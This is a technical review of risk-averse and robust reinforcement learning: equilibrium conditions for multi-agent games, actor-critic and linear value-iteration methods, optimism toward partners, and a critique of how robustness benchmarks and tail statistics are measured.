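$$\bar J_i = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\,p_i}[R_i] - D_i(p_i,\pi_{-i}) + \xi_i\,\nu_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

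The last term in $\bar J_i$ does not depend on $p_i$, so it does not affect what the adversary does. It gives $\bar J_i$ the curvature that the proof needs, and $\xi_i$ is the smallest number that achieves this. For entropic risk with the log-barrier, $\xi_i = 1/\beta_i$. The argument then has four steps.

1. All four players use a no-regret learning rule, meaning that over many rounds each does about as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done. Gradient steps are enough. The record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the four-player game.
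2. Replace that joint distribution with each player's average strategy, played independently. Every payoff is convex in the other players' strategies, so Jensen's inequality implies that this replacement cannot raise anyone's payoff.
3. Add up the payoffs. $R_i$ and $D_i$ cancel between each player and its adversary, leaving only the $\nu$ terms. With suitable weights on the two pairs, this sum is concave if $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 \ge \xi_1\xi_2$, and the replacement then cannot lower the total.
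4. If no payoff rises and the total does not fall, every payoff stays the same. The average strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the four-player game. Dropping the adversaries leaves a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium of the original game.

For entropic risk with the log-barrier, the condition is

$$\varepsilon_1\beta_1 \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon_2\beta_2}.$$

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, weaken the condition to $16\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\beta_1\beta_2 > 1$. They also prove that the equilibrium is then unique and that, for this pair of functions, the strategies change by at most a constant times any change in the payoffs. The conditions do not involve the payoffs. They also do not depend on the payoffs' units, since $\varepsilon$ is measured in those units and $\beta$ in their inverse.

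Zhang and Mazumdar explain the condition as a path between two easy extremes. A player with very high $\beta$ plans for the worst and ignores what the opponent is expected to do. A player with very high $\varepsilon$ plays almost the same strategy whatever happens. In both cases the players hardly react to each other, and mutual reaction makes equilibria hard to find.

The stakes determine how much strategic behaviour remains. The table shows how often the agent accepts the gamble when the opponent plays the harmful action with probability 0.1. The thresholds are calculated for two players with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$.

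| Risk aversion $\beta$ | No randomness | At the 2024 threshold | At the 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 45% ($\varepsilon = 20$) | 38% ($\varepsilon = 5$) |
| 1 | 1% | 4% ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 2% ($\varepsilon = 0.25$) |

At $\beta = 0.05$, an agent that meets either condition accepts about twice as often as it would without randomness. At $\beta = 1$ it needs little randomness, but it is so cautious that it almost always declines. A designer who wants moderately cautious players that rarely make mistakes may find that the theorem does not cover them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the equilibrium may still be easy to compute in a particular game.

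With more than two players, the requirement on each player's $\varepsilon$ grows with the number of opponents. The proof also requires a penalty that is jointly convex in the adversary's distribution and the opponents' strategies, and a KL penalty on the opponents' joint actions is not. If two opponents always play their first action and the adversary's distribution has them do the same, the divergence is zero. It is also zero if both always play their second action under their own strategies and the adversary's distribution. At the midpoint of these two cases, the opponents' actions always match under the adversary's distribution, but the opponents actually randomise independently and match only half the time. The divergence there is $\log 2$, whereas joint convexity would require it to be zero. The theorem can still cover every finite game, but with three or more players it needs a different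 penalty from the one in ordinary entropic risk.

### Thirteen games played by people

Mazumdar and colleagues compare the theory with laboratory data from 13 two-player games, 12 from Selten and Chmura (2008) and one from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003). In the Goeree game, the first player has a safe action that pays 200 or 160 and a risky one that pays 370 or 10, depending on what the second player does. In Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses the safe action 53% of the time. This figure depends only on the second player's payoffs, so it would stay the same if only the first player became risk-averse. With quantal responses, a player's own payoffs and risk aversion affect how often it plays safe, so the combined theory can fit a wider range of human behaviour.

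For each game, they found values of $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ that reproduce people's average strategies to within 1% and satisfy the condition for efficient computation. This is a fit rather than a prediction, because they chose the values separately for each game and did not test them on games left out of the fitting. The model also has four adjustable parameters, while the average play in each game consists of only two numbers, since each player has two actions. Repeated runs of the solver differed by about 2%, which is more than the stated 1% accuracy.

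The result shows that the condition for efficient computation allows humanlike play in these games, but not that people actually play this way. One could test that by fitting a single set of parameters to some of the games, predicting play in the rest, and comparing the errors with those of a risk-neutral quantal response model.

### Risk from the environment and risk from opponents

A Markov game extends an MDP to several players. The next state depends on everyone's actions, and each player has its own reward. A player now faces two kinds of uncertainty, over where the joint action will lead and over what the others will do. Mazumdar and colleagues give each its own penalty. With $H$ steps in an episode, they work backwards from the last one. At step $h$, the risk-adjusted value of a joint action $a$ in state $s$ is

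$$Q_{i,h}(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \min_{q}\Big\{\sum_{s'} q(s')\,V_{i,h+1}(s') + D^{\text{env}}_i\big(q, P(s,a,\cdot)\big)\Big\}.$$

For each state, the numbers $Q_{i,h}(s,a)$ form the payoff table of a matrix game. The player then applies its second risk measure to the opponents' choices in that game:

$$V_{i,h}(s) = \min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i,\;a_{-i}\sim p}\big[Q_{i,h}(s,a)\big] + D^{\text{opp}}_i\big(p,\pi_{-i}\big)\Big\} - \varepsilon_i\,\nu_i(\pi_i).$$

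Gonzales and colleagues argue that risk from opponents and risk from the environment must stay separate because opponents change their strategies as they learn, while the environment's dynamics stay the same. The separation also makes the problem easier to solve. Environment risk changes only the numbers in the payoff table, and the condition for efficient computation does not depend on those numbers, so a designer can choose any convex measure for environment risk. Both measures are nested, however, so a player's caution about opponents compounds over a long episode, just as caution about the dynamics does.

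Mazumdar and colleagues illustrate the method with two agents on a six-by-six grid with a cliff. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, but this drops to 0.5 when the agents are close together, so each makes the other's route more dangerous. In one setting, the first agent took a long way round the cliff, and the second kept out of its path and never reached its own goal. In a less cautious setting, the first agent waited in a corner until the second had passed, and both reached their goals by riskier routes.

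If the dynamics are unknown, simulating $N$ transitions for every state and joint action gives an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the number of joint actions is the product of the players' action counts, so five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state.

### A convergent actor-critic method

Many practical tasks have no fixed last step from which to work backwards. In discounted games that never end, computing even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is intractable. Zhang and Mazumdar give an actor-critic method that provably converges to a stationary risk-averse quantal response equilibrium in two-player games, with no assumption about how the players' rewards are related.

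The critic estimates a payoff table for each state. The two players and their adversaries then take gradient steps towards the equilibrium of that table, and the critic moves its estimates towards the value of the resulting strategies. The actor must learn much faster than the critic, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so that the strategies stay close to equilibrium as the table changes. The critic is then in effect performing Bellman backups with equilibrium values, each of which shrinks the error under the theorem's conditions. The error falls geometrically to a floor proportional to the critic's step size if the step sizes are constant, and more slowly to zero if they shrink.

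For a KL penalty, the proof also requires a discount factor below a threshold, so it does not cover players who put enough weight on the distant future. The method leaves out environment risk, though the authors expect most of their results to hold when it is included.

They tested the idea on three problems, and say that some of their settings fall outside the range the theory covers:

- In an inspection game, an inspector decides whether to audit and the other player decides whether to comply. Plain gradient steps never settled. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ they converged, and faster at higher $\beta$. The more risk-averse inspector audited less often and the other player complied more often.
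- In a gridworld where two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, ten risk-averse training runs followed similar reward curves, while ten risk-neutral runs varied widely and some may never have converged.
- In a game of tag, two chasers with a shared reward pursued a third agent whose policy was fixed. Over five runs, the average final reward was 36.7 for the risk-averse method, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two standard methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, scored 35.5 ± 4.9 and 30.2 ± 9.5.

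The lead over MAPPO is only about half a standard error. In the game of tag, the risk-neutral version of the same algorithm reached a similar final reward, so risk aversion made training steadier there but did not improve play.

### Value iteration with linear features

Gonzales and colleagues study games with too many states to list in a table. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and joint action, so the agent needs to learn only $d$ weights per player and step. Before each episode, their algorithm works backwards through the steps. It approximately solves each matrix game for a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, fits the weights to past transitions by regularised least squares, and adds a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of features.

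They measure regret by exploitability, the most that any player could gain in an episode by switching to its own best response. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total is at most about

$$L\,B\,\sqrt{K d^3 H^3} \;+\; K H\big(e_{\text{env}} + L\,(e_{\text{opp}} + e_{\text{eq}})\big), \qquad B = H\,(1+\varepsilon\log|\mathcal{A}|),$$

where $L$ limits how much the environment risk measure magnifies errors. The first term is the cost of learning, and it rises with $\varepsilon$. The three errors in the second term come from approximating environment risk, opponent risk and the equilibrium. This term grows in proportion to $K$, so the average regret per episode need not go to zero. With 100 steps, $L = 1$ and errors that add up to 0.01, the bound never falls below 1 per episode, when the highest possible return is 100.

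They also state that the equilibrium is unique "by construction" and changes smoothly with the payoffs. That requires enough risk aversion and randomness, as in Zhang and Mazumdar's theorem. The matching game with $\alpha = 1$, entropic risk with $\beta = 0.5$ and logit responses with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has at least two equilibria. In one, both players choose the first action more than 99.9% of the time, and in another they choose the second just as often. A program still has to select between them, and its selection can still jump as the payoffs change.

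The experiments compare the method with a risk-neutral quantal response version and with NQ-OVI, an earlier algorithm that solves for a Nash equilibrium at every step. The first task is a Stag Hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Two agents earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. When agents played with their training partners, the least cautious pairs hunted stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most cautious hunted hare and earned a return near 20.

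The paper is inconsistent about which agents were more cautious. A larger risk parameter means more caution in the formula, but the authors describe the agents with the smaller parameter as more cautious in the experiments. The agents' behaviour supports the authors' description. The formula implies that an agent with $\beta = 0.5$ should hunt stag only if its partner does so at least 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral agent, so caution should favour hunting hare. The code probably uses the inverse of the parameter in the formula.

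In a second test, the partner took a fixed action with some probability instead of following its policy. The hare hunters kept most of their return, and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these losses are relative to each agent's own undisturbed return. A pair that starts at 60 must lose more than two thirds of its return to do worse than a pair that starts at 20 and loses nothing.

Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together, gives better evidence. All the quantal response versions earned similar returns with their training partners, while NQ-OVI learned more slowly and earned less. When the partner took the fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while NQ-OVI, the risk-neutral version and the less risk-averse agents kept less than 40%. The risk-averse and risk-neutral versions started from similar returns,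 so a lower baseline alone does not explain the risk-averse agents' advantage.

Gonzales and colleagues then paired agents trained by different algorithms, a form of cross-play. The moderately risk-averse cooks earned two to three times as much reward as their NQ-OVI partners. This compares the partners with each other but does not show how well they did as a team. Deliveries earn a team reward, so the difference may come from the smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot. A cook could outscore its partner by doing more of these steps or by getting in the way. The team's return with different partners would be a better measure.

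### Optimism towards partners

Caution can stop partners from cooperating, as it did in the Stag Hunt. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reverses the dual formula, so that an imagined helper replaces the adversary:

$$V(s) = \max_{\hat\pi}\Big\{\sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)\Big\} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

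The helper may improve all the agents' joint strategy $\pi$, at a penalty. The result is entropic risk with the sign of $\beta$ reversed, so optimism about partners and risk-seeking are the same calculation. For the gamble at $\beta = 0.05$, the helper lowers the probability of loss from 0.1 to about 0.006, and the value rises from 4 to 8.0.

In the Stag Hunt, a risk-neutral agent hunts stag if its partner does so at least half the time. At $\beta = 1$, a risk-averse agent needs its partner to hunt stag at least 88% of the time, while an optimistic agent needs only 12%. Early in training, partners act almost at random, so an action that is rewarded only when both agents choose it looks worse than it is. Agents can learn to avoid it before either has learned to do its part, a failure known as relative overgeneralisation. An optimistic agent keeps trying such actions until its partner improves.

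The paper tests this on a small grid where the best joint position carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays to a neighbouring cell, while a poorer position carries no such penalty. With exact values, risk-neutral learning settled on the poorer position and optimistic learning settled on the best one. In a second task, two agents tilt a table to keep a ball centred. Over ten runs, the best optimistic setting scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning, an older method that learns less from outcomes that are worse than expected, and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These leads are about one and a half standard errors, so the grid result is the stronger evidence.

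The optimism fades as the agents settle on definite actions. Once the joint strategy is deterministic, any change to it has an infinite KL penalty, so the optimistic value equals the true one. But the poorer position on the grid is also a Nash equilibrium, and the theory does not guarantee that learning will avoid it. The sample-based algorithm also assumes deterministic transitions. If transitions were random, the same update would make the agents optimistic about transitions as well as about each other, combining two risks that the Markov game formulation treats separately.

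The paper considers only agents with identical rewards. Unlike opponents with other goals, these agents have no reason to exploit each other's optimism. If the agent in the gamble game uses this formula with $\beta = 0.05$ to evaluate accepting, it prefers to accept until the probability of harmful play exceeds 0.41. At that probability, accepting loses about 15 on average.

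## How robustness is measured

Papers use five kinds of test to support claims of robustness. A policy can do well on one and badly on another, because each test measures a different quantity and has its own typical error.

| Test | Quantity | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation in a small problem | Lowest expected return over the whole uncertainty set | No sampling error, but the set may not describe real changes |
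| Grid of changed physical parameters | Lowest and average mean return over the grid | Misses bad settings between grid points; noise makes the lowest score too low |
| New adversary against the finished policy | Mean return under attack | Too high if the adversary misses a stronger attack |
| Tail of the return | CVaR or a low percentile over test episodes | Rests on very few episodes |
| Cross-play or exploitability in games | Return with unfamiliar players, or the most a player could gain by deviating | Depends on the players chosen; too low if the search for a better response fails |

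### Exact values and parameter grids

In a problem with few states and a rectangular uncertainty set, a tester can use the robust Bellman equation to compute a fixed policy's worst-case return without running any episodes. The equation also gives the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve, so the tester can see how far the policy falls short. Tests on larger problems rarely show this gap.

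The answer depends on the set. In the earlier fork example, tossing a coin has a better guarantee than always taking the first action, but its guarantee is worse if the tester lets the adversary choose the probabilities for the two actions separately.

Researchers usually measure the robustness of a simulated robot's policy over a grid of physical parameters. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) divides the ranges of up to three parameters, such as friction and torso mass, into a uniform grid, runs the policy several times at each point, and reports the lowest and the average score.

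The lowest score on a grid is too high if the worst setting lies between grid points. Noise also biases it downward, because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be one that came out low by chance. Suppose a policy does equally well at all 1,000 points of a ten-by-ten-by-ten grid, with a standard deviation of 100 between episodes. With five episodes per point, each average has a standard error of 45, and the lowest average will typically be about 145 below the true value. A policy with the same true scores but half the standard deviation would appear about 72 points more robust. The tester can remove this downward bias by finding the worst point with one batch of episodes and scoring the policy there with a new batch.

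### Attacks on the finished policy

A newly trained adversary can find weaknesses that no grid includes, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence of robustness. Zouitine and colleagues tested RARL and a related method, NR-MDP, each against the adversary it had trained with. Each agent had already adapted to its opponent, so its score is a poor guide to how it would cope with a new one. On the cheetah robot, RARL scored −74 and NR-MDP 10,990, but the two adversaries had different powers, and Zouitine and colleagues warn against using such scores to rank the methods.

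A stronger test is to train several adversaries from different starting points, keep the most damaging one and evaluate the agent against it on new episodes. If random disturbances of the same size do more harm than this adversary, its training has failed.

A large language model can serve as the adversary without being trained for that purpose. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, gave one a description of the task and the current state and reward, and let it choose the false state that the agent would see. On a four-legged robot, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform noise did, but uniform noise is a weak comparison because it is not chosen to lower the return.

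### Five episodes out of a hundred

A paper that reports CVaR at level 0.05 from 100 test episodes is reporting the average of five returns. For $N$ independent episodes, with $q$ for the VaR at level $\alpha$, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\max(q-X,\,0)\big]}{N}}.$$

If returns are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, 100 episodes give a standard error of $0.1\sigma$ for the mean and about $0.25\sigma$ for this CVaR. A 95% confidence interval for the CVaR then extends about $0.48\sigma$ on either side of the estimate.

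Rare disasters make CVaR estimates much less reliable. Suppose a drone receives a reward of 100 for a completed flight and 0 for a crash, and crashes with probability 0.02. Its true CVaR at level 0.05 is 60. The table shows what a tester may find in 100 flights.

| Crashes in 100 flights | Probability | Estimated CVaR | 95% lower bound on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100 | 41 |
| 1 | 27% | 80 | 7 |
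| 2 | 27% | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 18% | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the highest plausible crash probability given the data. After 100 flights without a crash, that probability is 0.0295, because $(1-0.0295)^{100} = 0.05$. Crashes could then make up 59% of the worst 5% of flights, which gives a CVaR of 41. Raising this lower bound to 90 would take about 600 flights without a crash.

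The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the recorded episodes, fails in the first row. Every resample of 100 successes contains only successes, so the bootstrap gives a CVaR of exactly 100 with no uncertainty.

For returns that can take many values within a known range, one can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 95% confidence, the true probability of falling below any threshold exceeds the observed frequency by at most

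$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2N}}.$$

For 100 episodes this margin is 0.12, which is more than 0.05, so the inequality cannot rule out that the worst 5% of returns are all at the bottom of the range. It starts to give a useful lower bound on CVaR at level 0.05 only after about 600 episodes.

In a simulator, a tester can run more episodes, or make dangerous conditions more common and reweight the results, as some training methods do. Another option is to report CVaR at a milder level. At level 0.25, the estimate uses the worst 25 of the 100 episodes, but it measures less extreme outcomes than CVaR at a stricter level.

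Leaving out failed episodes discards the tail altogether. In their quadrotor test, Kim and Sreenath computed the tracking error only from flights that did not crash. Plain PPO's error of 18.2 cm therefore excludes the 40% of its flights that crashed. The paper reports crash rates separately, but the errors of methods with different crash rates are not directly comparable.

### Why more episodes cannot replace training runs

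The calculation above treats the episodes as independent samples from one policy. Papers usually make claims about a learning algorithm, which produces a different policy with each random seed. The 100 episodes often come from only a few training runs. For example, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains each method with five seeds and tests each resulting policy for 20 episodes per condition.

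If half of the variation in return comes from differences between the policies, those 100 episodes estimate the algorithm's mean about as precisely as

$$\frac{100}{1 + 19 \times 0.5} \approx 9.5$$

independent episodes would, each from its own training run. More episodes per policy barely help, since even an unlimited number could raise this figure only to 10. Chen and colleagues allow for the problem by resampling whole seeds when they compute confidence intervals.

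Training runs that go wrong are especially easy to miss when only a few seeds are used. If one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, five seeds will include no such run 59% of the time, and ten seeds 35% of the time. When a bad run is included, all five of the returns behind the CVaR estimate can come from it, so the estimate describes only that seed.

Using few seeds also makes comparisons between methods less reliable. With five seeds per method and similar variation, two methods' means must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations between seeds before a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. With ten seeds, they must differ by about 0.9. The five-seed threshold is equivalent to 2.3 standard errors of the difference, and the leads that Wu and colleagues reported for RACER never exceeded about 1.4 standard errors.

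Someone who plans to use one trained policy needs many episodes from that policy and can ignore the other seeds, while someone choosing an algorithm to retrain for each new robot needs many seeds. A paper with five seeds and thousands of episodes can describe the tails of its five policies' returns well, but it provides little evidence about the worst policy the algorithm might produce.

### Exploitability and cross-play

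For a set of strategies $\pi$ in a game, exploitability can be written as

$$\max_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big].$$

Exploitability is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a small game, a program can compute each player's best response exactly. In a large game, the tester trains a new player against the other players' fixed strategies. If training stops short of the best response, the measured exploitability is too low.

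The payoffs in the formula also need to match what the players are trying to achieve. In the earlier game where an opponent decides the outcome of the gamble, a risk-averse agent accepts one time in five and the opponent plays the harmful action about one time in ten. Always accepting would raise the agent's expected payoff by a little over 3, so exploitability in expected payoffs is well above zero. But the agent is already doing as well as it can by its own risk-adjusted measure. In a test that uses only expected payoffs, its caution would look like a failure to learn.

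Cross-play tests a policy with real partners instead of a best response. The result depends on which partners are chosen, and agents trained by similar algorithms may share behaviours that a human partner lacks. The number of pairings also overstates the evidence. Pairing five policies from one method with five from another gives 25 scores from only ten training runs, and one bad policy lowers five of those scores.

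### Three benchmark suites

Until recently, most papers on robust learning built their own tests, which made results hard to compare. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes RRLS and Robust Gymnasium as recent libraries built for robust reinforcement learning that are not yet widely used.

RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, has six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Zouitine and colleagues used five of them to compare TD3, a standard actor-critic method, with domain randomisation and three adversarial methods. In M2TD3, the adversary chooses the physical parameters that most reduce the agent's estimated value. In RARL it applies forces, and in NR-MDP it interferes with the agent's actions. The researchers built all the methods on TD3 and trained them for five million steps with ten seeds. They scaled the scores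 on each task so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

| Method | Worst case over the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Zouitine and colleagues caution that high variance often prevents firm conclusions. The main source of this problem is the task in which a humanoid stands up. If the published spreads are standard deviations over seeds, the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 on that task is smaller than its standard error, so it is useless as a unit of measurement. Without the humanoid, domain randomisation averages 0.64 in the worst case, and M2TD3 leads it by about three standard errors. Most of that lead comes from the four-legged robot, where domain randomisation scores 0.06. On the cheetah, domain randomisation is slightly ahead even in the worst case.

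Robust Gymnasium is much broader, with more than sixty tasks. It can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbances may be random or adversarial, and may occur in both training and testing or in testing alone. Gu and colleagues tested standard, robust, safe and multi-agent methods and found that performance generally fell under disturbance, most quickly when training had not included it. One safe learning method did better with disturbances than without them. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR as a possible measure of robustness but usually report ordinary performance, and their comparison leaves out domain randomisation and methods based on a risk measure.

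RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, compares 17 robust methods with 6 standard ones under 273 perturbation settings. Besides the disturbances in Robust Gymnasium, it covers delays between sensing and acting. The main comparison uses 220 settings, which Chen and colleagues sort into four levels of severity. Gravity, body shape and motor strength for the simulated walking robots change by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as severity increased. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe.

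Part of that lead comes from better underlying learners. Three offline methods that generate future trajectories scored 9.8 points above the average standard method, but only 2.5 points above the learner they were built on (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Domain randomisation and RARL together gained 6.6 points over their own base learners (interval 3.8 to 9.6). Three online methods that alter the learning rule gained 5.5 points, but this gain is harder to interpret because two of them trained for about five million steps and their base learner for two million.

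### Do guarantees beat domain randomisation?

Domain randomisation is a hard baseline to beat, even though it uses no adversary or risk measure. In RobustRLlib, a version built on the standard method SAC outperformed all the other online methods under changed dynamics and delayed actions. For the walking robots, its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10%. Methods trained against false observations outperformed it when observations or actions were disturbed.

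RRLS shows that M2TD3, an adversarial method, can beat domain randomisation in the worst case, but M2TD3 is a neural-network heuristic. Zouitine and colleagues left out methods that learn only from the nominal model. They describe these methods as better founded mathematically but weaker in practice because they cannot use samples from other models.

RobustRLlib includes RFQI, the offline method by Panaganti and co-authors with a sample bound and a hard limit on the dynamics. RFQI learns from fixed records, whereas domain randomisation needs a simulator, so the two are never tested in the same setting. Chen and colleagues also lacked a non-robust version of RFQI for comparison, so their averages do not isolate the effect of its worst-case calculation.

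The suite's tests of risk measures are similarly inconclusive. Chen and colleagues adapted Queeney and Benosman's method to PPO and tested it on a humanoid robot and on a robot arm that opens a drawer. They also tested SPiDR, which trains under domain randomisation and adds a safety penalty where its models disagree. On the drawer task, SPiDR succeeded 99.6% of the time and kept 84% of episodes within the safety limit. Plain domain randomisation succeeded equally often but never stayed within the limit. Its objective included no safety limit, which may explain much of the difference. A fairer baseline would combine domain randomisation with an ordinary safety constraint.

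Sometimes a robust method with a guarantee turns out to be a simple baseline in disguise. Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, study an adversary that can replace the nominal next-state distribution with one of its own choosing with probability $\delta$. Suppose rewards are never negative and there is a failure state from which the agent earns nothing. The adversary always sends the agent there, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

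$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\delta)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the ordinary equation with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the factor is 0.94 and the average run length it represents falls from 100 steps to 17. An experiment that compares the robust agent only with a standard agent at 0.99 would therefore measure the effect of planning less far ahead. The paper is mainly about constrained problems, where the thresholds and tests must keep the original discount factor.

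### When the test does not match the theory

Most guarantees cover a set of distributions around the nominal model, while most tests change a mass or a friction coefficient. In a deterministic simulator, even a 1% change in a robot's mass leads to a next state that has zero probability under the nominal model. The KL divergence from the nominal model is then infinite, so a guarantee over a KL ball around that model does not cover the changed robot.

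Kim and Sreenath point out that fixing the parameters for a whole episode tests adaptation to a changed setting rather than robustness over a rectangular set. The random forces in their quadrotor simulation change at every step, so they come closer to testing that robustness. Zouitine and colleagues make the same point about the parameter sets in RRLS, and add that methods based on robust value iteration may therefore not learn the best policy for the test.

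Researchers can reasonably reply that real changes are not confined to the theoretical set either, and that users care about heavier loads and worn motors. A good result outside the set is useful evidence about the method, but it does not confirm the theorem. To check that the theory describes the program, researchers need a second test inside the set, which is easiest in a small problem with an exact answer. Chen and colleagues also found that the kind of disturbance a method targets did not reliably predict where it performed best.

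### Choosing the radius and the risk level

Almost every robust method has a setting for caution, and choosing it by looking at the test results gives the method an unfair advantage over a baseline with no setting to tune. Suppose ten radii are equally good and each test score has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average, which is nearly as large as the robust methods' lead at RobustRLlib's most severe level.

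The remedy is to choose the radius on one set of disturbances, report results on another, and give the baselines the same amount of tuning. A plot of performance against the radius also shows whether the advantage depends on one lucky value.

Domain randomisation has the same problem, since someone must choose its ranges. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that ranges that included the test conditions did not consistently beat narrower ones, though one might expect them to have an unfair advantage. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well even though the test conditions lay outside its range. Broader ranges cover more cases but make the task harder to learn, and the best width varied with the task and the algorithm.

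### The price in ordinary conditions

A worst-case score alone can favour a policy that performs poorly on average. In RRLS, RARL beats plain TD3 in the worst case but does worse on average over the same grid. M2TD3 improves on TD3 by both measures, but its average performance is well below that of domain randomisation.

Defenders of robust methods can argue that lower ordinary performance is acceptable in exchange for protection against bad conditions. Whether it is depends on how likely and how harmful those conditions are, which a benchmark cannot measure. A benchmark can at least report performance under nominal conditions, on average, and in the worst case. The two columns for RRLS cannot be added directly, because each is scaled by a different gap between TD3 and M2TD3, so a user would need the raw returns to combine them.

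### From simulators to hardware

The tests of EPOpt, Queeney and Benosman's method and RAPO described earlier all took place in simulation. Simulators let researchers try conditions that would destroy a robot and repeat them thousands of times, but they include only the disturbances that somebody programmed.

Domain randomisation has worked on real robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom that learned in randomised simulation to turn objects using vision. A later version, whose training ranges widened as the policy improved, manipulated a real Rubik's Cube. The survey also describes 2018 work on a four-legged robot in which randomising the dynamics was not enough. The policy transferred only after the researchers improved their model of the motors, and they then randomised only the remaining uncertainty. This suggests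 that measuring a motor accurately can be better than training for every way it might behave.

Researchers can also use hardware to check whether simulated disturbances are realistic in size. Chen and colleagues recorded delays of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians on a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Both values matched the second of the four severity levels in their simulated tests, so the tests also covered worse conditions than those measured. In those tests, a policy that works from camera images and language kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur, which an uncertainty set for the dynamics would not have included.

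Tail estimates are hard to obtain on a real robot because they require many trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure. For a rate of 1% or more, it takes 299.
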